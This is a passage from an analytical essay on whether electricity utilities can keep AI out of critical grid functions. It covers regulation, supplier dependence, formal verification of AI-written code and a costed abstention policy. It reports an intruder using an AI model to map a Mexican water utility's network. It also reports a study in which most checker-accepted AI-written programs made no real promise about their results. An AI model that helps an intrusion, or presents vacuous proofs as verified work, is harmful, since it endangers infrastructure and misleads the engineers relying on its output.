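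None of these is a ban on learned models in critical systems. The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not its use to control or protect infrastructure. The promises about nuclear weapons reserve the launch decision for humans but don't rule out using AI to inform it. The conditions for reactor protection are so demanding that they may amount to a ban for now, but a supplier with better evidence could meet them without a change in the law.

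### The Carnegie study

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 3 December 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, argues that adoption of AI is outpacing protection against its risks. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have. It argues that the stakes are now higher, because the failure of an AI-enabled control system could cut off power or water.

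They also describe a mutual dependence. AI helps to manage the grid, while the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator's model runs in a distant data centre, a blackout that brings down the communications link could cut staff off from the model just when they need it to restore power, even if the data centre has backup generators.

Pendleton and his co-authors warn that "the window of time is limited" for building in resilience. They want operators and governments to act now, before AI becomes so embedded that changing course is difficult and prohibitively expensive. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They also think the current wave of investment is strong enough to pay for extra safeguards.

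How quickly the window will close is a matter of judgement, but the reasoning fits what happened with the EPR reactor, whose hardwired backup was easier to add at Hinkley Point C than at Flamanville 3, where construction was further along. European law also creates a deadline, because it will largely exempt systems that private operators have in place before the high-risk duties take effect. The study assumes that infrastructure will use AI and examines how to make that use resilient. An operator persuaded by the study might still put a learned model in control, while keeping an independent fallback and staff who can run it.

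## Whether operators could realistically abstain from AI

An operator who rejects the Carnegie study's assumption could keep learned models out of certain functions, much as EDF and AREVA kept software out of a backup shutdown system. People disagree about whether such a refusal would work, and whether it would be wise even if it did.

### The case for abstaining and the cases against

One argument that abstention is feasible is that an operator would only have to keep AI out of a few devices, which it could list, lock and inspect, and could still use AI in the rest of the company. The relays that trip faulty lines are already fast enough, and several manufacturers sell conventional ones. A learned model would have to be much better to justify the trouble of testing it. American reactor owners similarly isolate their innermost control networks but use the internet elsewhere.

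Sceptics can answer that operators may never get to decide whether to use AI. It can arrive in a supplier's update, in the program an engineer uses to calculate relay settings, or on the phone of a technician who asks a chatbot why a breaker won't close. Operators also have little leverage over the suppliers they depend on, so they can't easily turn down the next version of a product. In this year's SANS survey, Zorz reports, only 10% of respondents could operate indefinitely if their main automation supplier disappeared tomorrow, and 58% would be down within a year.

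Management may not want to refuse AI anyway. Robert M. Lee of Dragos writes in the company's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that chief executives, boards and investors are pressing operators to adopt AI. He thinks companies would be less eager to adopt the same products if they weren't called AI. He also reports early deployments of AI agents that make operating decisions at sites such as battery and wind farms.

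A different objection is that abstention would do harm even if it worked. Dispatchers and crews make mistakes, and a wrong switching order can kill a worker or black out a town. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a learned model run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that staff had set by hand because conventional controllers couldn't manage the task. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools that would support grid operators in real time. If such tools prevent more failures than they cause, an operator that refuses them is accepting extra accidents. Few people would blame the operator, because nobody can identify which accidents AI would have prevented.

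These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are most convincing for different functions. Safety gains from AI are most plausible in planning and maintenance, where few people propose to abstain, and least plausible for a relay that already works.

### Whether anyone can check the boundary

An inspector can open an old relay and see its coils and contacts, but can't reliably tell from reading a program whether a person or a model wrote it. A ban on AI-written code is therefore much harder to enforce than a ban on models running inside a device.

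A large language model needs gigabytes of memory or a link to a data centre, and a typical protective relay has neither. A small neural network is easier to hide, since a few thousand numbers would fit in a controller's memory beside its ordinary settings. The buyer depends on the supplier's documents to know whether a product contains one. The joint guidance of December 2025 encourages operators to demand a list of a product's software components, including where the product contains models, according to CyberScoop. A supplier could leave something out, but the buyer would then at least have a claim under the contract.

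Once the utility has approved a device's program, it can compare the approved version's digital fingerprint with that of the program in the field. A match shows that nobody has changed the program. It doesn't show that the approved version was free of learned models, so the utility must also check that version for them.

Advisory tools are harder to keep track of because many run on the supplier's computers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can update a model, and so change how a tool behaves, without altering the configuration records that utilities keep under NERC's CIP-010 standard. One expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. If the supplier agrees, a contract that fixes the model's version and requires complete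 logs would solve much of this.

Thomas and Scarola's definition of a digital device included hardware if engineers had used software to develop its logic. An equally strict definition of AI abstention would exclude any program that a model had helped to write. Few operators could enforce it, because programmers now use AI routinely and a supplier may not know whether its subcontractors or the volunteers behind an open-source library did so. The practical rule is to bar models from the running device and to test all code equally rigorously, whether or not AI helped to write it. The sceptics are still partly right, since AI will shape critical systems through the programs it helps to write.

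### Attackers with AI

Rare equipment used to have some protection because few attackers would bother to study it. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says that there might be only 12 of a given system in the world, but an attack that works on nothing else can now be worthwhile because it costs "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". His company sells security services and the figure is surely rhetorical, but it is plausible that such attacks have become cheaper. According to Dragos, an intruder in the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used an AI model in January 2026 to explore the network and identify an industrial gateway.

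Isolation protects equipment even from an attacker who understands it well, because an AI model can't send commands to a system it has no connection to. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, and some had default passwords or none. Disconnecting them would have closed that route whether or not the attackers used AI.

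There is also a strong case for using AI in defence. The OT Cyber Coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants before writing its November 2026 report, which makes 18 recommendations on basic security, AI-enabled defences in control networks, and resilience during disruption. More than 100 companies have separately called for infrastructure operators to get wider access to defensive AI, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). Security companies have an obvious interest in such advice. A better reason to follow it, from Wieczorek, is that AI agents can write protections for those 12 rare systems, a market too small for any conventional security product.

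Some operators also can't rely on isolating their systems. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security…* (2026), John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, calls the coalition's advice great but 15 or 20 years late, and says disconnecting some old systems would cause serious operational problems. Close monitoring may be the best protection available for such systems.

An operator can combine isolation with defensive AI by letting the AI read but not act. A data diode can send a copy of the control network's traffic to an outside model, which looks for signs of intrusion and alerts staff. However, an automated attack may finish before anyone reads the alert, while a model that could block messages inside the control network might cut off a healthy substation on a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to let the model cut only the link between the office and control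 networks, a stage in the isolation plans that CISA and its partners recommend. If the alarm is false, managers lose their reports for an hour but customers keep their electricity, provided the utility has already prepared the control network to run alone.

### What machine-checked proofs change

Engineers have long distrusted software partly because they can test only a tiny share of its possible inputs. Formal verification avoids this limit. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The engineer then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, and a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. Until recently this work took experts years, so few companies could afford it.

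That has changed quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these into proofs about all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

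It doesn't matter that an AI wrote the proofs. As Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* before these results, if a model hallucinates an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one. For a property that engineers can state exactly, a proof is a good answer to the old objection that tests can only support an estimate of how often a program fails, because a valid proof covers every demand within its assumptions.

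However, Anthropic's proofs show only that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that it computes the right answer, so a shutdown program that never tripped the reactor could pass. They also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Many industrial controllers run several tasks at once, and faults can arise from the timing between them.

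Other teams are removing some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete program on the x86 processors found in most servers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, goes well beyond ruling out crashes. It proves security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that stealing a user's keys today would not expose earlier messages. The team's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that nobody has proved and people have to trust.

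Those 26,000 lines are only 1/250 as much to read, but an error in them could make a proof worthless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is now choosing the right specification and assumptions, rather than writing proofs.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how wide this gap can be. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write simple programs using a published method, and the checker accepted 99.1% of them on one set of tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal promise about their result, and only 1.9% made one that referred to a separately defined specification. The method had not asked for such promises, so the result shows more about how little "verified" can guarantee than about the model's ability. Their own system requires the link to a specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs still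 failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification demands only a result that isn't negative, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass.

Protection software can fail in this way too. The one latent error that Bickel found let a trip computer keep using an old reading after both its sensors had failed. If the specification had called for that behaviour, a proof would have confirmed the mistake. Four channels running the same proven program would also share any error in its specification, so proofs reduce the risk of common-cause failure but don't remove the need for diversity. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. An operator should ask which property the proof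 covers and under what assumptions.

These advances make conventional software easier to trust, which weakens the case for relays. They make learned models only slightly easier to trust. Researchers can prove limited properties of small neural networks, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognising every dangerous condition on a grid. AI may therefore make abstaining easier, because an operator could use a model to help write an ordinary control program and prove it correct, then run that program with no model in it.

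### Cost and staffing

In planning and maintenance, the pressure to adopt AI is probably greater than the pressure to go digital was in any of the earlier cases. Wilden reports that demand for electricity is rising, partly because of data centres, and that utilities are using AI to forecast it and to decide which equipment to repair first. Skilled workers are also retiring. Lee describes boards that want AI in general, whereas shareholders were not demanding digital relays at Limerick.

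In protection, by contrast, replacing a relay's logic with a learned model would save no wages, because relays already run without staff. Conventional digital relays are also still in mass production, unlike the analog equipment at older reactors. Utilities would lose this advantage if manufacturers began putting models in every new relay, so a utility that wants to abstain should secure long supply contracts before then.

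Abstaining from AI would be hardest in the control room. Dispatchers work around the clock, and an AI system that could do part of their job would save a utility money every year. It would also create a new dependence. Lee expects a shake-out among AI companies and asks operators what they would do if a supplier went bankrupt and its system vanished overnight. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators have also audited how utilities use AI and cited a "growing dependency" as a risk. An audit is far weaker than the veto that protected several of the older refusals, but it could lead to a veto.

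### Skills that people rarely use

Falling back to human control works only as well as the operators' skills allow. The best evidence on unused skills comes from aviation. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

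If the same holds for the grid, crews will remember how to open a breaker. Dispatchers are more likely to struggle to keep an accurate picture of the network in their heads, which is the job an AI adviser would take over.

Advice from AI may wear skills down quickly. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall, and grid dispatch is very different work. Still, the doctors had kept practising throughout. Regular work alongside AI evidently didn't protect their ability to work without it, so a utility needs to schedule practice with the AI switched off.

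### An abstention policy for a transmission utility

A hypothetical utility serves two million customers and has 400 substations, 20 of them priority sites, and 4,000 protection and control devices. The policy below bars learned models where a wrong action would do immediate damage.

| Function | What AI may do | How the utility checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tripping faulty lines | Nothing | Supplier declarations and software fingerprints |
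| Disconnecting customers to save the grid | Nothing | The same, plus tests of the fixed settings |
| Switching breakers remotely | Nothing | No network path from any AI tool to the switching system |
| Planning outages and restoration | Advise | Logs, and wrong advice planted in simulator sessions |
| Forecasting and maintenance | Advise | Monthly comparison with a conventional forecast |
| Detecting intruders | Read traffic and cut the office link | One-way link and a log of every disconnection |
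| Writing settings and code | Draft and look for errors | An engineer's own specification, a separate calculation and tests |

Inspectors check the fingerprints on a random sample of devices. If 1% of the 4,000 devices ran unapproved software, a sample of 299 would have at least a 95% chance of including one of them. This calculation uses the same formula that gave the size of an election audit.

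A ban could fail unnoticed during planning, because dispatchers may come to accept every AI suggestion. At priority sites, dispatchers therefore write their own switching plan before they see the AI's. In the simulator, trainers plant wrong recommendations and count how many the dispatchers catch. If they catch 59 out of 59, the utility can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of such errors. The rate may be lower in the control room, since people expect traps in a simulator.

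The utility practices two fallbacks. Each of its five control-room crews works one shift a month without AI, and has 30 minutes at the start to produce a correct picture of the network and a safe plan. Four times a year, crews also run five of the 20 priority substations by hand for 48 hours while dispatchers track every breaker by telephone, so that each substation is covered once a year. Any dispatcher may switch the AI tools off when their advice conflicts with instrument readings, without asking a manager first.

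The following costs assume that an employee costs $100,000 a year and works 1,800 hours. The other quantities are also rough assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing suppliers, specifications and code | 4 engineers | $400,000 |
| Inspecting devices | 299 devices, 8 staff hours each | $133,000 |
| Shifts without AI | 60 shifts, 16 extra staff hours each | $53,000 |
| Manual-switching drills | 4 drills, 576 staff hours each | $128,000 |
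| One-way links | 2 at $250,000, lasting ten years | $50,000 |
| Dispatchers whom AI might have replaced | 2 round-the-clock posts, 5 people each | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | about $1.8 million |

The total comes to about 90 cents per customer. More than half of it is wages, which is the least certain item because the utility could save them only if AI could really do the dispatchers' work. The utility would need the manual drills against cyberattack even if it had no policy on AI. Keeping models out of the relays costs little beyond the inspections and supplier reviews, which supports the view that abstention is feasible for narrow protective functions.

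A policy of abstaining from AI could remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply if it has no conditions for lifting it. For relays, the utility would first run a learned model on real faults without letting it act. To show that the model misses no more than one fault in 1,000, the utility would need about 3,000 faults without a miss, which would take ten years at 300 faults a year. Replaying recorded faults from other utilities would be faster, but retraining the model would restart the count. The model would also have to detect faults that conventional relays miss, and do so without causing many false trips. Even then, the conventional relay would stay in place and could still trip the line on its own.

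For remote switching, the utility would want a fixed program between the AI and the breakers that blocks dangerous commands, such as opening a disconnect switch under load. Engineers could specify exactly which commands to block and prove that the program blocks them. If the AI's plans were then safer than the dispatchers' over a full year, and the crews could still pass their drills without the AI, the utility could let it switch equipment remotely, starting with substations outside the priority list.

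The utility should not be able to lift the ban on its own. It could file the policy with its state regulator and agree to seek permission before weakening it, as reactor owners must with their cybersecurity plans. Otherwise a board could drop the policy in the first year that dispatchers were hard to hire. The savings from AI would look largest then, and the crews would be least able to cope if the AI failed.
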